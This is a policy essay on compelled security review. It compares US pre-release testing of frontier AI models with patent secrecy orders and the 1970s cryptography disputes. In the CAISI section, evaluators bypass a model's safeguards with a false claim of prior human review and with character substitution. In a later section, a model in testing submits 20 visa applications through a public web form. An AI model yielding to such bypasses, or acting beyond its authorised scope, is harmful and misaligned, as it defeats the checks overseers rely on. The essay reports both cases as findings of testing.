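# Compelled security review of private technology: patent secrecy orders, encryption export controls, CFIUS agreements and what they offer for testing frontier AI

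## What compelled security review means, and how the United States tests AI models today

In a compelled security review, the government examines privately owned technology for national-security risk, and the owner cannot refuse without losing something the law controls. An inventor who defies a secrecy order on a patent application can lose the patent. In the 1990s, a software company that would not show its encryption product to the government could not lawfully export it. A foreign investor who rejects the terms of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that screens foreign acquisitions for security risk, can lose the deal. American officials have run such reviews for decades. In June 2026 they used export controls, which they had earlier applied to encryption, against two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Bills now before Congress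 would make government testing a condition of releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Whether the older reviews are a good pattern for such testing depends on the details of how they worked.

Several other kinds of government testing superficially resemble compelled security review. One is procurement testing, where the government examines what it means to buy and a firm that dislikes the terms can refuse them and lose the customer. The consequences of refusing can be serious. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. Defence contractors then had to verify that they used none of the company's models in government work, according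 to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*. The government applied this pressure as a buyer, however, and Anthropic could go on selling to everyone else.

Security review differs from ordinary product safety regulation in purpose and openness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars to protect the people in them, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, contrasts this practice with AI testing. Security reviewers worry about what a hostile state or a criminal could do with the technology, and they often keep their methods, and sometimes their reasons, secret.

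In a voluntary evaluation, a firm gives officials access and can withdraw it. Almost all federal testing of AI models has been voluntary, though in practice the line between voluntary and compelled can blur. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that AI companies cooperate because they think resisting would hurt them more than complying. That may well be right, but fear of displeasing officials differs from legal compulsion because the firm cannot look up what it stands to lose and has no decision to contest.

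### Six questions

Reviews that do fit the definition still vary a good deal. Six questions bring out how.

1. What triggers review? It can be a filing that the owner makes anyway, a published technical threshold, or an official's judgement about a single product.
2. What hold does the government have on the firm?
3. What must the firm hand over? A written description is one thing and source code another. For AI the most sensitive item is the model weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working model.
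4. How long does review last, and what is the default rule? The default rule settles what happens if the agency misses its deadline: the technology is released or it stays blocked.
5. What conditions can follow, and who checks that the firm keeps them?
6. What appeal or compensation exists?

The default rule, which determines what happens if a review misses its deadline, can matter more than the deadline itself. A 30-day limit does little for a firm if its product stays blocked after the limit passes. But if the product is then cleared automatically, an understaffed office can let dangerous technology out simply by being slow.

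### The reporting duty of 2023

The first federal attempt at compulsion in AI required developers to report information about their models but did not require them to hand over the models. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the document library AGORA now lists as defunct under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards defence needs, to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests. The companies ran the tests, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rescission also ended the reporting requirement.

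Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, think a president could not use the same Act to compel review of the models themselves. Title I of the Act lets the president direct firms to accept defence contracts and give them priority. Title III lets him encourage production of critical goods with loan guarantees and grants. Title VII, which contains miscellaneous administrative provisions, lets officials gather information through testimony or by inspecting a firm's books, records and properties. Officials usually use this power to find weak points in supply chains, and Ball and Frazier conclude that forced disclosure of a model does not fit neatly anywhere in the Act.

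Their argument seems stronger against taking a model than against the 2023 duty, since a test report is much closer to a business record than a working model is. They also dismiss two other statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, in a couple of sentences. Their list, published in May 2026, omits export controls, which the administration turned to a month later.

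### The agreements with CAISI

After the reporting duty ended, federal testing relied on agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Under agreements signed in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements made no provision for telling the public about the testing and left out other frontier developers.

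The second gap narrowed on May 5, 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently renegotiated their existing agreements. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier lab now participates, but Meta was not among the five companies.

Developers give testers access to unreleased models, and sometimes to versions with weakened safeguards. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing only that version shows how well it refuses but little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. The newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, which puts the number of evaluations by then at more than 40. In earlier testing with Anthropic, evaluators found that they could bypass safety mechanisms by claiming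 that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. The company patched both weaknesses.

The office doing this work is fragile. It has no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld noted. The administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job over his ties to Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS News, that the White House had recently had the staff reporting informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that findings could be softened to suit the industry,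 while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more money. Companies that signed up for technical evaluation by a standards body may find themselves dealing with a more political office.

### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Mythos model did much to bring the White House into testing. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, which Ball and Frazier estimate would take a human 20 hours. In May Trump prepared an order on pre-release review, but he dropped it at the last minute after technology executives lobbied against it. The draft set a review window of up to 90 days. Accounts differ on how binding it was. CPO Magazine describes it as more compulsory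 than what followed, while EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes submission as voluntary under the draft as well.

Trump signed the revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), first has agencies build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and codebreaking agency, then consults other officials and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days, with their confidential information and intellectual property protected, and work with officials to choose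 "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not meet the definition.

Section 3(b)(ii) of the order places the 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which could be well ahead of any public launch. Many descriptions of the order get the period slightly wrong. CPO Magazine, for example, places it before public release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would comply with the text.

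Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. It limits only what officials can draw from that section and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. The export order against Anthropic's models came later the same month. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose model leaked out of a federal test would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

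Judged by the six questions, Executive Order 14409 has a time limit and a trigger, though the trigger is classified. It does not legally bind the firm, and it needs no default rule because firms can release models without waiting for the government's answer.

The agencies had until August 1 to produce the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on August 3 that they had met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A Semafor columnist, in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, was not very worried about the secrecy. He argued that the science of testing is so young that there is little to hide yet, and that the government would want to keep whatever it learns about offensive cyber capabilities private anyway.

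De Mooy has a good reply, which is that the government can publish its thresholds and still keep its methods secret. For years, export rules listed the key lengths at which encryption products became controlled, so companies could work out their own obligations while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Some secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, since developers could train a model to do well on a test they had seen, but keeping developers from knowing whether they are covered is much harder to justify. Hacking skill is harder to express as a number than key length, though, and any published threshold would need frequent revision.

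By September the framework was still unpublished, and federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

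The testing remained voluntary into December 2026, although the administration was using stronger language. In October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. In response, the White House task force on AI declared that companies must disclose and fix such incidents as a national-security obligation. It named no penalty for companies that stay silent, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). On December 3, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September, and the companies agreed to hire their own external auditors by the end of the year, according to *US administration officials met with signers of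 AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

### The dispute over voluntary testing

Some members of Congress want a statute instead. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and co-sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that the government should examine powerful models before deployment because private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do so, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. The Congressional Research Service had already identified the likely failures of a voluntary scheme: a major developer declines, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find anything. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories wrote that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026). Opponents of a mandate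 worry mostly about delay. Trump said that he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, and one security executive warned in CPO Magazine that burdens on American models could push users towards foreign ones that are harder to govern. Ball and Frazier add that a mandatory regime would probably be unlawful. They also consider it unnecessary, because no lab wants to be known as the company that skipped federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks. The legal objection was to a president acting alone, and a statute would largely answer it. The argument about reputation is stronger, but it works only if the public can find out who skipped the test, and the present framework doesn't require companies to disclose this.

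## Patent secrecy orders: how the Invention Secrecy Act works on private inventors

A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention and withholds the patent on it. The government first used these orders in the First World War, under an act of October 1917, and resumed them in the Second, under an act of July 1940. It used them because a published patent on a better fuse, for example, would also show others how to build one. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, and the Patent Office then publishes the description.

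Both wartime powers were temporary. The peace treaty that the United States was about to sign with Japan in 1951 would have ended the orders still in force and opened those inventions to the public (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). Congress responded with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which became law in February 1952 and extended the power to peacetime. The act covers inventions that the government owns or paid for, as well as inventions in which it has no stake. Orders on inventions in which the government has no ownership interest, called John Doe orders, are the only ones that compel outsiders. Most orders apply to government-sponsored work, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has pointed out that in those cases the government is in effect silencing itself.

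### From the filing to the order

Every patent application triggers the review, including provisional applications and international ones filed through the U.S. patent office. The inventor's citizenship doesn't matter, according to Locke's *The Invention Secrecy Act* (2019), but the act applies only to inventions made in the United States. Applicants submit only the application itself, and they have a strong reason to describe the technology completely because the patent depends on it. Security reviewers therefore get a full description without having to ask for one.

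The first screening is quick. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* reports that 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do it as a side duty, spending a little more than two minutes on each application. The figures come from a motion two unions filed in October 2025, in a lawsuit over executive orders that had taken away their bargaining rights on national-security grounds. The unions had an obvious reason to understate the security work, but the numbers are plausible. At two minutes each, the 600,000 applications a year that the motion mentions would take 20,000 hours, or about 800 hours per screener.

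The Patent Security Category Review List, a catalogue of sensitive subjects from the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, helps determine which applications to refer. The last edition publicly available in full dates from 1971. It covers chemical warfare agents, but also solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. When the government released the 2009 edition, it blacked out nearly everything except broad headings such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply". The standard application form has a box about secrecy orders, but the regulation it cites does not explain what might threaten national security.

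Nestor thinks the government could publish much more of the list. Her best evidence is that the United Kingdom released its own 2008 list with few redactions, and the two countries cooperate so closely on patent secrecy that their lists are presumably similar. The usual objection is the "mosaic theory", which holds that an adversary can assemble harmless pieces of information into a harmful whole. That seems a weak reason to hide an entry as general as components for amphibious combat vehicles, but a stronger reason to hide narrow entries, which could show foreign governments which emerging technologies the Pentagon values most.

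Under Section 181 of the patent statute, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents refers a private application to the defence agencies if, in his opinion, disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. This threshold is lower than the one for suppressing an application. The agencies are the Defense Department, the successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, and any other agency the president has designated for this purpose, such as the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Each person who sees the application signs a dated acknowledgement, which goes into its file.

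If one of these agencies concludes that disclosure "would" be detrimental, it notifies the Commissioner, who must issue the order. Under Section 181, the Commissioner cannot weigh the agency's opinion against the inventor's interests. The section does not define national security or provide for a hearing before the order is issued.

The agencies sometimes decline to have an invention kept secret, even when the inventor asks. In *Farag v. DTRA*, a 2007 case that Nestor recounts, an inventor had applied for a patent on what he described as a cheap, fast way to separate the uranium isotope used in nuclear bombs, and he requested a secrecy order. The Defense and Energy departments refused. He sued to get one, later adding a claim for $500 million, but the court found the danger from someone reading his application too remote to give him standing. An outsider cannot tell whether the agencies doubted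 that the process would work or had some other reason. The case shows how poorly even an inventor who is alarmed by his own invention can predict their decision.

A separate time limit applies when an inventor wants a patent abroad. The inventor first needs a foreign-filing licence, because a foreign application would send the description of the invention out of the country. The American filing counts as a request for this licence, and the patent office indicates on the filing receipt whether it has granted one. If six months pass with neither a licence nor a secrecy order, the applicant may file abroad anyway, so the default favours release. Locke notes that this period fits the international deadlines, since an applicant who wants to keep the benefit of the American filing date must file abroad within six months for an industrial design and twelve for an ordinary invention.

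If an inventor files abroad early without a licence, any resulting American patent is invalid unless the office grants a licence retroactively, which it does only for genuine error. Samsung applied for a retroactive licence about two and a half years after an American filing and renewed the petition four times, but lost because it could not show that it had acted diligently. The courts have been equally strict about what the office must see. In *Application of Gaertner* (1979), the applicant filed a second application containing new material more than a month after filing nine foreign counterparts of it. The court upheld the rejection, even though one new example used a well-known chemical compound, because the office had not received the new material before it went abroad.

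Anyone who breaks a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. The patent office can also treat the application as abandoned, which forfeits any claim to compensation. The government's leverage over an applicant who has received no order is mostly its power to withhold the patent. An order adds the threat of prosecution, so the applicant can no longer simply give up the patent to avoid the government's restrictions.

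### What the inventor may still do

Secrecy orders vary in severity. A Type I order works much like an export control. It lets the inventor disclose the invention domestically for legitimate business purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, and file for patents in countries that have reciprocal security arrangements with the United States. Locke lists 18 such countries, including Britain, Japan and Turkey. A Type II order requires the owner to handle the invention as classified material, under a security agreement with the Defense Department. A Type III order bars disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent. Agencies outside the Defense Department also use this general form. A private inventor without a security agreement would normally face Type I or Type III, which differ greatly in how much they restrict building a business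 around the invention.

The order applies to the invention itself, so it also covers other applications with the same subject matter. The inventor must also act on disclosures he made before the order arrived. If he told an American in the United States about the invention, he must warn that person about the order and the penalties. If he told a foreign national, he must not mention the order to that person, and must instead report the person and the details of the disclosure to the Commissioner.

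While a secrecy order is in force, the Patent Office continues to examine the application but does not grant the patent. An applicant who receives a final rejection must complete the filings for an appeal to keep the application alive, but the office will normally not schedule a hearing until the order ends. If a patent later issues, the office extends its term to make up for the delay, though demand for the invention may have fallen by then.

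In peacetime, a secrecy order lapses after one year unless the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The statute does not limit the number of renewals. During a war, orders continue without annual renewal until a year after the fighting ends, and during a national emergency declared by the president, they continue until some months after the emergency. In practice, agencies renew their peacetime orders. The Patent Office rescinded no orders in fiscal 2021, when nearly 6,000 were in effect, and one application by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas spent ten years under an order.

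An inventor can petition the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to rescind the order, modify it or permit a particular disclosure. The office forwards the petition to the appropriate defence agency for decision, so the inventor is asking the security establishment to reverse its own decision. If the petition is refused, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Few inventors petition. USPTO's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates five petitions a year for rescission and 20 for disclosure or modification. The numbers are probably low largely because government contractors have little reason to object to orders on their own military work. But a private inventor who does not know why the agency wanted the order will also struggle to explain why it is wrong.

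### How many orders there are

The government releases yearly totals of the inventions it has suppressed, but does not say which ones they are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's figures for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, which end on September 30.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New John Doe orders |
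|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The total has been growing for years, from 5,445 at the end of fiscal 2013 (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The office imposed 95 new orders in fiscal 2015, 121 in 2016, 132 in 2017 and 85 in 2018 (Federation of American Scientists, 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018).

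The only figures for fiscal 2025 come from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a patent attorney's video for inventors, which gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new John Doe orders. An increase of 72 in the total would fit the trend, and 18 is an ordinary number of John Doe orders. But Hansen names no source and the Patent Office series ends with fiscal 2024, so both numbers are unconfirmed.

The 2025 union motion gives a much lower count of about 50 new orders a year. That is close to the official figures for fiscal 2020 and 2021 but not to any since. The average from 2020 to 2024 was 135, and the 2024 figure is about seven times the motion's. The unions probably relied on figures from around 2020, because the motion also gives 600,000 applications a year. Nestor cites 597,175 ordinary (utility) patent applications for 2020, whereas USPTO (2026) counted about 475,000 new filings in fiscal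 2025, though the two counts may define an application differently. Using the fiscal 2025 count of filings, roughly one application in 1,300 drew an order in fiscal 2024.

The jump in 2024 came from the military. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. Type II orders for classified material rose from 8 to 94, with another 9 for applications of foreign origin. Recorded John Doe orders fell to zero that year. There was only one in 2022, compared with 29 the year before and 25 the year after. The Patent Office's table does not explain either drop. Private inventors may have filed little or nothing sensitive in those two years, but a change in how officials classified the orders could also explain swings that large.

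Nestor writes that the vast majority of secrecy orders fall on government inventors or contractors. That is true of the 6,000 or so orders in effect, but in the more regular years private inventors have often received a much larger share of new orders: 43 of 85 in fiscal 2018, 21 of 45 in 2020 and 29 of 61 in 2021. Even so, they never received more than 49 in any of the years above, out of several hundred thousand applications, which helps explain why so few cases have reached the courts.

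### Compensation

Congress recognised that a secrecy order could ruin an inventor, so section 183 lets applicants claim compensation for damage the order caused, the government's use of the invention, or both. Inventors can take an administrative or a judicial route. On the administrative route, the inventor applies to the agency that asked for the order, but only after the Patent Office has found the invention ready for a patent apart from the order. The agency can settle the claim in full. If the two sides cannot agree, it may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just compensation, and the inventor can sue in the Court of Federal Claims or a local federal district court. On the judicial route, the inventor waits until the patent issues and goes directly to court. Either way, the right to claim ends six years after the patent issues.

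A suit can go ahead while the order is in force. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court held that a judge could hear such a case behind closed doors if doing so posed no serious risk of revealing military secrets. But the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a trial, and the court must dismiss the case if its subject is a state secret. An inventor with a right to sue may therefore be unable to use the evidence needed to win.

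An inventor can pursue a claim diligently and still lose, as happened to a munitions inventor named Linick. He had been under a secrecy order for more than five and a half years when he sent the Secretary of the Army a fourteen-page claim with three appendices. He offered to cooperate and periodically asked whether the Army needed anything more. The Army gave him no decision for two years. When he sued, it argued that the court had no jurisdiction because he had not named an exact sum and the Army had not finished with his claim.

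In 2011 the Court of Federal Claims sided with Linick on both points. It held that the act does not require an exact sum, only a claim that allows meaningful settlement negotiations, and that an agency could not keep an inventor out of court by failing to act on his filings. But in 2012 the same court rejected Linick's claim. It found that he had not shown that he suffered any actual damage, or that the secrecy order caused the damage he alleged. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 2013.

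Proving damage is the hardest part of almost any claim like his. An inventor normally shows what a patent is worth by pointing to sales, licences or interested buyers, but a secrecy order stops him from seeking them. Hansen similarly notes that there is no evidence of value for inventions that have not reached the market. The problem is less severe under a Type I order, which allows some domestic business, but Linick's defeat suggests that courts will not relax the ordinary rules of proof for inventors under secrecy orders.

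Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic did get money. In July 2007 they filed for a patent on a way to protect military and civilian aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force had the application placed under a secrecy order. They sued in May 2014, seeking compensation and arguing that the order violated the First Amendment. The court dismissed part of the case in September 2015, and that December the government settled for $63,000. The sum was modest for an invention the government had thought important enough to suppress, and it came more than eight years after the filing. But a settlement is weak evidence of what a court would have awarded, and agencies may have settled other claims without a lawsuit.

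Other inventors' claims have failed at an earlier stage. In *Constant v. United States* (1989), the claimant wrote to the agency that he would appreciate a settlement as soon as possible, but did not supply the details it then requested. The court held that he had not made a proper claim. It also held that issuing a secrecy order is not in itself a taking of property for which the Constitution requires payment, which leaves inventors largely dependent on the terms of section 183. Inventors can also claim for the government's use of an invention, but Locke concludes from *Honeywell v. United States* (2012) that the use must result from what the inventor disclosed. The government therefore owes nothing if it came up with the same idea independently. Inventors will often find it difficult to test whether it did, because the evidence may be classified.

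A House committee reviewed the act in 1980 and called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", and Nestor repeats that verdict 46 years later. The published cases support her, although there are too few to say how often a well-documented claim would succeed. Section 183 also offers nothing to people other than the applicant, such as engineers who might have built on the invention had they known of it. A 2019 Harvard Business School working paper by the economist Daniel Gross studies the consequences of invention secrecy using the Second World War orders.

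The Damnjanovics' free-speech claim failed for a different reason. A John Doe order looks like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2013 that nobody seemed to have challenged an order on this ground. When the Damnjanovics did, the judge agreed with the Air Force that there was nothing left to declare unlawful because it had since lifted the order.

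The inventors best placed to raise the argument are therefore those still under an order. They risk prison if they reveal too much, and the government can ask a court to exclude their evidence. Nestor proposes letting inventors preserve the claim until after the order ends, much as a court can suspend a filing deadline, which would at least produce a ruling. She concedes that the act as a whole may well be constitutional, because some inventions would be dangerous enough to justify a ban. She also concedes that the better challenge would come from an individual inventor against whom the government has a weak case.

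### Inventors who do not apply

The act also reaches only people who apply for a patent. Locke observes that nobody else has to disclose an invention to the Patent Office, so a firm can keep its method as a trade secret and the screeners will never see it. But without a patent, the firm cannot stop a competitor who independently works out the same method from using it. It may also have trouble selling the idea, since a buyer wants to know what it is before paying and, once told, has little reason to pay.

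The government therefore has the most power over an individual who has to sell or license an invention to profit from it, and much less over a company that can keep its method secret and sell what the method produces. An AI developer that sells access to a model while keeping the weights on its own servers is such a company, and it could leave the weights out of any patent application it did file.

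An inventor can also avoid a secrecy order by publishing before applying for a patent. In 1979, the year after secrecy orders were placed on cryptographic inventions by George Davida and Carl Nicolai, the director of the NSA said there would have been no question of an order if the individual had chosen to publish in academic journals. American law allows an inventor to publish and then apply for a patent within a year. Nestor argues that changes that took effect in 2013 expanded this option by protecting more kinds of disclosure, including sales and public use abroad. She is right about the law, but the practical effect may be small because most other countries refuse a patent on an invention that is already public. A firm with foreign markets therefore has good reason to file before disclosing its invention.

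The House committee thought the arrangement unfair to outsiders, who could either give their discoveries to the public without owning them or seek a patent and risk losing control of them. For a security reviewer, the defect is that inventors decide whether the government sees their technology, and those who most want to avoid review can lawfully do so by never applying for a patent. Export controls can still restrict what these inventors send abroad, but they don't give an examiner a description of the invention.

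## The 1978 cryptography secrecy orders and the voluntary review that followed

The secrecy orders on George Davida's and Carl Nicolai's inventions were part of a wider dispute over whether the government could control cryptographic research. Until the 1970s, nearly all advanced American work on codes took place inside the government. Then academics, among them Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Each user publishes a key that encrypts messages and keeps private a related key that decrypts them. A rush of papers, books and conferences followed (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). This alarmed the NSA because published research could show foreign governments that their codes were weak or teach them to build better ones.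 The agency also protects American communications, with equipment that stays in service for decades. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, noted that some machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and published research on newer designs could shorten their working life.

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, about a symposium it had scheduled. He warned that several papers on cryptography could expose their authors and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The export rules listed cryptographic devices as munitions and also covered unpublished technical data about them. Since foreigners could attend the symposium, presenting a paper there might count as an export. Meyer worked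 for the NSA, but he wrote as an IEEE member and gave only his home address.

The IEEE went ahead. Stanford researchers, including Hellman, consulted the university's lawyers before presenting their work, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

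Meanwhile, the NSA made official approaches about research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff replied that they had already checked and been told no such directive covered research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), one of the visitors said they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for technical comment, but it would not accept secret advice to reject a proposal without giving a reason.

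### The orders on Davida and Nicolai

Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device to protect computer data. A foundation affiliated with the university applied for the patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, the foundation, Davida and one of his graduate students received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. It let them discuss the device only with federal agents. It did not state why the device threatened national security, how long the order would last or how to appeal.

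The order was difficult to obey. Davida first learned of it in a telephone call, while students waiting to see him listened. It required him to name the people to whom he had sent his technical report, but the department's secretary might have sent the report to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of any leak.

The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the director of the NSF, which had helped pay for the research. Before the director could respond, the Milwaukee Sentinel printed the story and the New York Times picked it up. Within days, newspapers across the country were carrying it. On June 15, eight weeks after the order was imposed, Davida received a one-paragraph notice lifting it.

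Nicolai and his partners, William Raike and David Miller, had applied for their patent in the same month as Davida's foundation. Their invention was an inexpensive scrambler for telephone and radio conversations, which they planned to sell. The NSA obtained a secrecy order on it at about the same time as the order on Davida's invention. The inventors used a lawyer and a publicist, and Nicolai accused the agency of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on October 11, 1978, after nearly six months, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

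The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, explained the two orders differently. He called Davida's a bureaucratic error. The material had already appeared in print, and a middle manager had requested the order without senior review. Inman then set up a higher-level committee to review such requests, and it found this one unwarranted. But he said he had personally authorised the order on the scrambler, after the reviewers disagreed, because he believed uncertain cases should be decided in favour of national security. He also said the reviewers disagreed under the new procedure, which he introduced only after the publicity about Davida. The dates make more sense if he kept an existing order in force than if he approved it at the start.

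Publicity seems to have helped these inventors more than a formal appeal could have. Between 1958 and 1980 the Patent Office sent only three appeals against secrecy orders to the Commerce Department, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary ruled. The publicity also changed the NSA's use of secrecy orders. By March 1980 the agency had only seven in force. Six covered inventions of the 1930s and the seventh dated from 1967, so none restricted the new academic work.

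### The Justice Department's opinion

Export law was the government's other possible means of control. On May 11, 1978, about three weeks after Davida received his order, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent the president's science adviser, Frank Press, an opinion concluding that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas and information developed by private scientists and mathematicians. The office had found almost no relevant case law. The closest comparison was the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone creates it, and apparently nobody had challenged those controls on First Amendment grounds either.

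The opinion allowed that a requirement to submit cryptographic information before publication might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and the necessary procedural safeguards. Within months, in a case about missile and rocket components, a federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the export rules, but only after reading them narrowly to cover data closely tied to specific items on the munitions list. The Justice Department responded that the ruling helped with blueprints but did not settle the question of cryptographic ideas.

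Neither the department nor Press published the opinion. It became public in February 1980, when a House subcommittee put it in the record of a hearing. Inman told the subcommittee that the opinion did not bind the NSA, and that the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it. For almost two years, researchers had therefore faced export rules that some of the government's own lawyers thought partly unconstitutional, and could not cite the opinion in their defence.

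### Inman's proposal

Inman thought the government had too little power over private cryptography. Secrecy orders covered only inventors who applied for patents, and he acknowledged in a January 1979 speech that he knew of no limits on publishing cryptographic work within the United States. He wanted authority like that in the Atomic Energy Act. He originally sought mandatory review before publication, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019).

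The speech set out conditions for any such restriction. It should apply only to a core of critical information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. The government should have to justify each restriction and get a court's approval, perhaps from a special court able to handle secrets. Anyone who lost money should receive full and prompt compensation. These terms were considerably more generous than those of the Invention Secrecy Act and came fairly close to the safeguards that the Justice Department had said a lawful scheme would need.

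The value of the restriction depended on how much intelligence the NSA would lose without it. Hellman argued that the loss would be small because only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment, and they were catching up. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the NSA could break only 4 per cent of the traffic it intercepted. The United States, as the most computerised country, also had the most to lose from weak civilian encryption. Inman replied that the country had already lost vital information because of publication, but that he could not describe the cases in public. He also testified that academics had not yet produced an idea new to the government. His agency was more worried about what they might discover over the next ten years. Outsiders could not check either claim, which made it hard to ask them to accept a legal duty on the NSA's word.

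### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had called for a dialogue with universities, and the American Council on Education, an association of colleges, arranged one. Its Public Cryptography Study Group first met in March 1980, with money from the NSF. Wallerstein gives nine members, while Foley describes a group of more than 20 people, which may include the observers who attended. The members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Davida represented the IEEE's computer society. Baum, who as chancellor had protested against the secrecy order on Davida, chaired the group.

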